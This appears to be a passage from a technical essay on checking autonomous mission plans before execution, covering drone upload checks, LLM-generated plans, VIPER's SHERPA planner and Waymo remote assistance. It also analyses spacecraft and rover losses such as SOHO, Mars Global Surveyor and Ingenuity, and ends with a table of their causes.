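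The boundary check in PX4's published code, as of 2025, can also miss a violation because it tests each waypoint but not the line between two waypoints. Suppose a drone has to fly between two waypoints on opposite sides of a forbidden circle with a radius of 100 metres, and each waypoint is 150 metres from the circle's centre. Both waypoints pass, although the straight line between them crosses 200 metres of forbidden airspace. PX4 can still react to the boundary in flight by stopping or returning, but the mission will fail.

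The upload check does not calculate whether the battery will last either. A 12-kilometre mission at 10 metres a second takes 20 minutes, and PX4 will accept it for a drone that can fly for only 18 minutes. During the flight, PX4 monitors the battery and can send the drone home or make it land, but this protects the drone only if a safe landing place is within reach.

A plan can pass these checks, and even expert review, and still fail in the air. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested five language models on plans for a drone and an uncrewed boat that carries it to its take-off point. One task was to look for unauthorised people or vehicles around a crane. For four of the models, all the plans counted as correct, but only 85% to 95% succeeded in simulation. For the fifth, 46% of plans were correct and 40% succeeded.

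A feasible plan may also carry out the wrong mission. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), GPT-5 wrote plans and specifications for systems with several controlled components, and another program tried to turn them into working controls. This succeeded for 91.4% of the missions, but the controls matched the original request for only 87.9%, so about 1 in 26 of the feasible results was wrong. An autopilot cannot detect this kind of error because it never receives the original request.

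### Supervising a rover on the Moon

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. With the return trip, relays and processing, a driver on Earth may wait up to about ten seconds to see the effect of a command. That delay is too long for steering with a joystick, but the driver can still supervise each short movement.

VIPER is a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. Its drivers will send it waypoints no more than 8 metres ahead. At its top speed of about 20 centimetres a second, it moves 2 metres in ten seconds, so the drivers can often stop it before a small problem becomes serious. Covering the 246 metres of Perseverance's second AI-planned drive this way would take at least 31 commands, and the drivers could look at new pictures before sending each one.

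Close supervision does not help if the rover is in the wrong place when the Sun or Earth disappears. Near the pole, both stay close to the horizon, and hills cast long shadows that move quickly. VIPER is solar-powered and can operate for about ten hours in shadow. It can stop safely for an hour almost anywhere, but only a few places are safe for the roughly two weeks each month when Earth is below the horizon. Before each of these periods, the rover has to reach a safe haven, a parking place where it will never be in shadow for more than 50 hours at a time.

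Planners therefore need to work out the route long before the drive. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that does this for VIPER. SHERPA uses maps of slopes, sunlight and radio contact, and plans routes only on slopes of up to 15 degrees. NASA's *Overview of Mission Planning for the VIPER Rover* (2022) adds that the rover must drive in sunlight, except on planned scientific visits to areas of permanent shadow.

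SHERPA treats the mission as a series of decisions with uncertain results. Its model gives a probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* will lead to state *s*′. The state could include the rover's position, the time and the battery charge. Each action also has a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), for example for reaching a scientific site. The value of an action is its own reward plus the average value of what may follow:

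*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *V*(*s*′) is the value of continuing as well as possible from state *s*′. There are too many possible futures to calculate them all, so SHERPA simulates many of them and spends more time on the promising ones. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the best main plan, from landing to the end of the mission.
2. It looks for bottlenecks, the points where the mission is most at risk.
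3. It works out a contingency branch for each of these points.
4. It simulates the full plan with different speeds, activity times and power use, and with breaks in communication.

An invented example shows why a branch is useful. Suppose Earth will set in 60 hours. The rover should need 20 hours to reach a drilling site, 10 to drill and 20 to drive to a safe haven, which leaves 10 hours to spare. If the ground is harder than expected and the first drive takes *t* hours, the second will probably take *t* hours as well. The rover can drill only if

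*t* + 10 + *t* ≤ 60

so it has to arrive by hour 25. If it arrives between hours 25 and 30, it should skip the drilling and continue to the safe haven. If it is going to arrive after hour 30, it has to turn towards another haven before it reaches the site. With these rules worked out in advance, the team does not have to find them under time pressure.

Uncertainty makes the rule stricter. If the drilling is worth 10 points and the rest of the mission 300, drilling is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of missing the safe haven by less than 10/300, or about 3.3 percentage points. This limit depends on the points people assign, and scientists and engineers may disagree about them.

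The team used SHERPA to choose among 88 possible landing sites by comparing the missions that could start from them. NASA says the program can run thousands of mission simulations and produce several routes for the team. People can edit a plan and have SHERPA test it again. Another program then adds the detailed path and the timing of radio passes. SHERPA's routes have a resolution of 20 metres, so the drivers and more detailed planning handle avoiding individual rocks.

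These tests share some weaknesses with the plan. The same model of the rover is used to write and test the plan, and the simulated operators respond to trouble as trained operators are expected to. SHERPA's developer Edward Balaban told Aerospace America that nobody would know the rover's effective speed until its wheels were on the Moon. If the real speed is lower than every speed in the simulations, the plan's branches will come too late. The team plans to update the route with real measurements, particularly while the rover is parked at a safe haven.

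NASA's Moon rover VIPER has not yet flown, so it has provided no evidence from operations. NASA cancelled the mission in July 2024, then chose Blue Origin in September 2025 to deliver the rover to the Moon in late 2027.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars plan their own movements several times a second, and nobody approves each plan. When the software cannot determine what to do, it can send a request for help to a person. The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines this help as remote assistance if the person gives information or advice while the car continues to drive itself, and as remote driving if the person steers or brakes.

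*Fleet response* (2024) describes how Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, provides remote help to its cars. If cones block part of a street, for instance, the car can send a question and its camera views to a human agent, who may answer the question, mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The car's software uses this advice along with its own sensor data, and does not have to follow it. Waymo defended this arrangement before a US Senate committee in February 2026.

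On a rover mission, people check what software has written, but here the car's software checks what a person has suggested. This makes sense because the car has newer and more complete information. At 15 metres a second, a car travels almost 4 metres in a quarter of a second, so a path that was clear in the agent's picture may already be blocked. The car can test the path against its latest measurements, for example by using the reachable sets described earlier.

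That test works well for catching a path that runs through a parked van, but not for judging what something means. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider lost control and fell, though the car did not hit him.

A similar mistake happened in Austin in January 2026, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board. A Waymo car asked an agent whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car passed the stopped bus. A month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator because its software could let cars pass stopped school buses.

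In both cases, the car's check failed to prevent the error. The car sends such a question because its own software cannot answer it reliably, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer it receives.

As one remedy, the software could require a second agent to agree before the car moves if the first says that the bus's signals are off. If the first says that they are on, the car can wait, which delays it by a minute. The second check would catch some slips, but both agents would be looking at the same pictures, so an unclear view could mislead them both.

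Asking more people also takes time, and a waiting car can itself be a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but some sent requests for confirmation first. This created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

A power cut can quickly leave too few remote agents to answer every car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Suppose each car sends one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That would keep roughly 25 agents busy. If a power cut raised the rate to three questions an hour, the work would need 75 agents, and the queue would grow until power returned or the cars sent fewer questions. After an actual power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information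 about outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. Reducing questions this way shortens the queue but also gives people fewer chances to correct a car.

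## Where have checks before upload failed?

Investigators have traced the loss of some spacecraft to a single command file, and we can see from these losses which layer of checking let the mistake through. People wrote all the plans in this section, most of them before language models existed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. But a check that accepts a wrong memory address will accept it whether a person or a model wrote it. Language models also make several of these errors, such as dropping a step or mistyping a value.

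### Phobos 1

The Soviet probe Phobos 1 was on its way to Mars when controllers sent it a software upload on 29 August 1988. According to The Space Review, a one-character error switched off the system that kept the probe's solar panels facing the Sun. The batteries ran down, and controllers discovered the problem only when the probe missed a scheduled radio session on 2 September. They gave up on it two months later. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeev, who headed the institute responsible for the probe, said somebody had left a character out.

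Engineers needed the switch-off command only for tests on the ground, but the flight software still executed it. Histories of the mission often add that the computer meant to check every command was out of order that day, and that a controller sent the upload without waiting for it. No public inquiry report appears to confirm this. If it is true, the remedy is transmitting software that blocks any file without a recorded pass from the checker.

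The error also shows a limit of checking command names. The faulty upload triggered something the probe could do, so checking it against a list of real commands might not have helped. A list of commands forbidden in flight would have been a better safeguard.

### SOHO

SOHO, a solar observatory run by the European Space Agency (ESA) and NASA, stopped communicating on 25 June 1998. The joint investigation board blamed errors in two stored command sequences and the decisions that followed, and found nothing wrong with the spacecraft itself (NASA/ESA, 1998).

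SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring roll. Gyro A controlled roll in safe mode, the fallback that the spacecraft enters when it detects a fault. Gyro B detected excessive roll. To reduce wear, the operations team changed the command sequence A_CONFIG_N in February 1997 so that it could stop Gyro A. Any sequence that stops this gyro must also enable a function that restarts it in safe mode. An engineer from the manufacturer had explained this by email, but the new version of A_CONFIG_N left out the command to enable the function. The mistake did no harm for 16 months because nobody used that part of the sequence.

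The team had tested its changes on a NASA simulator, but nobody read through the code and nobody outside the team reviewed it. The sequence also kept its old name, so a reviewer who saw only the sequence names in the day's script would not have seen that it now stopped a gyro. The two outside experts who knew the spacecraft best could not read the language the sequences were written in.

On 24 June the team ran a calibration and a thruster manoeuvre back to back for the first time. NASA's simulator had indicated problems with the timeline, and ESA's simulator gave different results. Staff were still analysing the difference while the spacecraft carried out the plan. The simulator also lacked some of the software changes already made on board.

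The failure then developed over one evening:

1. A second faulty sequence left Gyro B on a setting that made the roll look 20 times faster than it was. SOHO entered safe mode at 7:16 p.m. local time.
2. The team corrected Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. During recovery, the thrusters tried to cancel a roll that did not exist and caused a real one. SOHO entered safe mode again at 10:35 p.m.
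3. Gyro A now showed no roll and Gyro B correctly showed some. The team decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off.
4. The roll increased until SOHO lost its orientation towards the Sun. Contact ended just before 12:44 a.m.

Either sequence error would probably have been survivable without the other. The wrong setting would have led to an ordinary safe mode, and the missing command mattered only once safe mode began. The team had considered each change separately, which is a poor way to find such a combination. A program could have caught the omission with one rule, written in the temporal logic described earlier:

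always (Gyro A stopped → restart function enabled)

But the rule existed only in people's memories, an email and an older sequence. A language model asked to edit A_CONFIG_N would not have the rule unless somebody supplied it.

The team also had time to recover, because the designers had built safe mode to last at least 48 hours, but each time they began recovery almost immediately. According to NASA/ESA, checking at any point in those five hours whether Gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss. A quick recovery from a similar shortcut in March had given the team false confidence.

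The board recommended reviewing every sequence changed since launch and validating the whole script whenever any part of it changed. It also called for both agencies to approve changes to non-routine scripts and for an independent assessment of the simulator. Engineers eventually regained control of SOHO. By December all its instruments were working, though ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) noted that the spacecraft no longer had a spare roll gyroscope.

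### Viking 1 and Mars Global Surveyor

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for more than six years when controllers sent it new battery-charging software in November 1982. The upload overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Controllers tried to reach it for about four months and failed. No public inquiry report appears to exist, so it is unclear what they had checked before the upload. A useful check would have compared the addresses that the upload would change with a map of what was stored there.

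NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor to a similar mistake 24 years later. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to September 2005, when the team updated an antenna angle in the orbiter's two control systems at different times and with different precision. The two values differed by about a ten-thousandth of a degree, which had no practical effect, but the team decided to make them match. In June 2006 it sent the correction to the wrong memory address.

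The upload disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency. These errors had no effect until five months later, on 2 November, when a routine command moved a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software classified the panel as stuck and turned the orbiter to an emergency orientation that exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not power the orbiter alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. Because the antenna pointed away from Earth, controllers could not see or correct the problem.

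The team had tested the upload on the ground, but only to confirm that the numbers arrived at the specified addresses, not to see how the orbiter would behave when it used them. The upload passed verification, but its specification was wrong. Simulating the day of the upload would not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only in an emergency. Engineers could have found it by loading the file and then simulating an emergency, or by comparing the entire memory before and after the upload to look for unintended changes.

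NASA's board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It also noted that budgets and staff had shrunk as the mission went on, though it found no direct evidence that this caused the loss. Mars Daily's *Report Reveals Likely Causes Of Mars Spacecraft Loss* lists a more thorough review of unusual changes to stored data before upload as one of the remedies.

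Both uploads damaged the data the spacecraft needed for communication, so operators could not send a correction. A team could require extra review for any file that changes such data, and could ask whether the change is worth making at all. Leaving the tiny difference alone would have been the safest choice for Mars Global Surveyor.

### Opportunity and Spirit

In April 2005, the rover Opportunity was driving backwards across a plain of sand ripples. The planners had sent it a 90-metre drive with no checks for slip along the way, an approach that had worked on similar ground. After about 40 metres, the wheels began to slip in a ripple about 30 centimetres high, later named Purgatory. They kept turning for the equivalent of the remaining 50 metres and dug themselves in.

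The commands were valid, and the pictures showed the ripple. JPL said afterwards that the rover had crossed dozens of similar ripples, but this one was slightly taller and had a steeper slope, about 15 degrees in places. The pictures could not show how firm the sand was. The planners had relied on experience from earlier ripples, and a simulation based on the same experience would probably have predicted a successful drive.

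Opportunity's wheels spun for 50 metres at Purgatory, and freeing the rover took more than five weeks. Engineers reproduced the situation in a sandbox at JPL before trying to free it. The wheels then turned far enough for 192 metres before the rover had moved about one metre. Afterwards, planners added slip checks to long drives, so the rover stopped at intervals to measure its slip and ended the drive if the slip was too high. Checks every 10 metres would have limited the wheel spin at Purgatory to at most about 10 metres. The rover already had software to measure slip, but it ran slowly on the rover's computer, so using it all the time would have shortened every drive.

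NASA's Spirit rover got stuck on Mars in spring 2009 while driving backwards, dragging a front wheel that had failed three years before. The other wheels broke through a crust that looked like ordinary ground, into loose sand. Neither a height map nor a picture of the surface can reveal such a layer. After months of sandbox tests, the team began trying to drive Spirit out in November, but a second wheel failed. In January 2010 NASA declared the rover stationary. Because it could not tilt its solar panels towards the winter Sun, it ran short of power, and its last signal came that March.

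A slip check limits how deep a rover digs before it stops, but it does not show whether the next metre of ground will hold. Spirit's case is therefore harder to remedy than Opportunity's, and no published driving rule appears to have come from it alone. The closest thing to a direct check is to drive a short distance, measure the slip and sinkage, and have people look at the new tracks before sending the rest of the drive. This takes at least a day each time. It would make sense for a rover with a failed wheel, because past drives with six working wheels are a poor guide to what it can escape from.

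### Ingenuity's last flight

The helicopter Ingenuity estimated its movement by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Its designers expected pebbly, fairly flat terrain and no more than five flights. By January 2024, it had flown 71 times and reached an area of steep sand ripples with few features to track. Flight 71 ended early there because of navigation trouble.

For flight 72, on 18 January, the team sent a short plan to climb straight up to 12 metres, take pictures to work out the helicopter's position, and land. The helicopter still had to land on the same sand, although a shorter flight would normally be a sensible precaution. According to an investigation by JPL and the company AeroVironment, the navigation system could not find enough features from about 20 seconds after take-off. The helicopter probably touched down on a slope while moving sideways too fast.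 The jolt tilted it so quickly that the rotor blades broke, and it never flew again.

The commands appear to have been correct, but the plan lacked a condition on where it could run, such as a minimum number of trackable features at the landing site. The team could have estimated this by running the tracking software on earlier pictures of similar sand. The condition would have been most useful several flights earlier, when Ingenuity could still go around the ripples. Once it was standing among them, the team had to either attempt a risky flight or leave it there.

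A later helicopter would need to avoid featureless ground or navigate without relying on surface texture. A planning program, including one based on a language model, would need to account for this limit, because featureless sand can look like an ideal landing site on a map of slopes and rocks.

### Autosub2

The British underwater vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in February 2005, on its second long mission there. It carried a script to travel under the ice, take measurements and return to the ship. The first mission had gone well, so this script was at least similar to one that had worked.

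John Strutt's inquiry, published by the National Oceanography Centre in 2006, could not establish the cause of the loss. It considered an unintended abort or a power failure most likely, probably because of a hardware fault introduced when the vehicle was built or assembled. A better check of the plan would therefore probably not have helped, as with the timing fault on Remote Agent. An abort makes the vehicle float up, and under an ice shelf this leaves it pinned against the ice, where no ship can reach it.

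The missing check concerned the vehicle's reliability. Afterwards, engineers in Southampton developed a formal way to estimate the risk before a mission. Experts reviewed each fault from earlier missions and judged how likely it would be to cause a loss under ice, and the vehicle's owner decided in advance how much risk was acceptable. In this assessment, a fault can count as fatal even if it would only end a dive early in open water. In 2009 the successor vehicle, Autosub3, completed six missions beneath another Antarctic glacier, covering about 500 kilometres. This result is encouraging, but the team had also improved the hardware and run long trials, so the success was not due to the risk assessment alone.

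### How often commands go wrong

The cases above can show how a check fails, but not how often, because famous losses are a biased sample. Suppose a team writes 1,000 faulty plans. Software stops 900, reviewers stop 80, and one of the 20 that get through ends the mission. The inquiry will describe how both checks failed, but nobody will publish a report on the 980 plans they stopped. Command errors are also only one way to lose a spacecraft. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* includes losses from hardware faults, such as an electrical failure on the weather satellite TIROS-1.

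Incident reports from ordinary operations are less biased. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* covers 1,580 reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991 and classifies 38% of the errors as human. This figure is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't measure how likely a command is to be wrong.

JPL has studied the chance of a "command file error", which it counts whether or not any harm results (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013, *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors*). The count includes mistakes in a file, mistakes in preparing or delivering it, and files that the team should have sent but did not. *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* (Meshkat) presents a model of one project in which the chance of an error is 1.65% on average, 1.84% early in the mission or during critical events, and 0.78% on the quiet journey between them. These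 are outputs of a model, not measured rates.

If the percentages apply to each file, a team that sends 50 files a month has a 68% chance of a month without errors in the quiet phase and a 40% chance in the critical one. One month without errors is therefore weak evidence of how careful the team is. Meshkat makes the same point about a long run of months without errors, since the project may have been sending few commands and repeating familiar ones.

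The number of files sent and the novelty of the operations predicted errors best, as NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) also reports. The number of commands in each file was a weaker predictor. Meshkat's forecasting tool raises its estimate of the risk of an error by half in months with unfamiliar work. SOHO's compressed timeline and Mars Global Surveyor's memory correction both involved unfamiliar work. If language models let a team send twice as many files, the team should expect about twice as many errors, even if each file is as reliable as before.

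Better procedures can reduce the rate of command errors. JPL reviewed its whole uplink process after a series of these errors on four missions, including Mars Global Surveyor. NASA's *Uplink Command Errors* (2005) says that nine recommendations from the review lowered the error rate on later missions, but its summary does not give the size of the reduction. The two most important recommendations were to give every command a unique, clear identifier and to train teams regularly. Mars Global Surveyor's fatal upload came the year after NASA published this lesson, which suggests that fixing known kinds of error did not protect the orbiter from an unusual one.

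When a software simulator is part of the cause, Meshkat's model gives a 60% chance that the simulator was hard to use and a 17% chance that it was not realistic enough. A team may therefore gain more from making an existing simulator easier to use than from adding detail.

### The cause of each failure

Most of these failures had several causes, and choosing the main one requires judgement. The entries for Phobos 1 and Viking 1 are the least certain because neither has a public inquiry report.

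| Case | Main cause | Contributing cause | Most useful missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phobos 1 | Check not run | Rule missing | Proofread the upload and block commands meant for ground tests |
| SOHO | Check not run | Reviewer misled by an unchanged name; vehicle state unknown | Independent review of the changed sequence |
| Viking 1 | Rule missing | Unclear | Compare the upload with a map of the memory |
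| Mars Global Surveyor | Check not run | Rule missing | Simulate an emergency after loading the file |
| Opportunity at Purgatory | Model wrong | Check not run | Measure slip during the drive |
| Spirit | Model wrong | None clear | Drive a short distance and inspect the tracks |
| Ingenuity | Model wrong | Rule missing | Require enough trackable features at the landing site |
| Autosub2 | Vehicle state unknown | None clear | Assess reliability for missions under ice |
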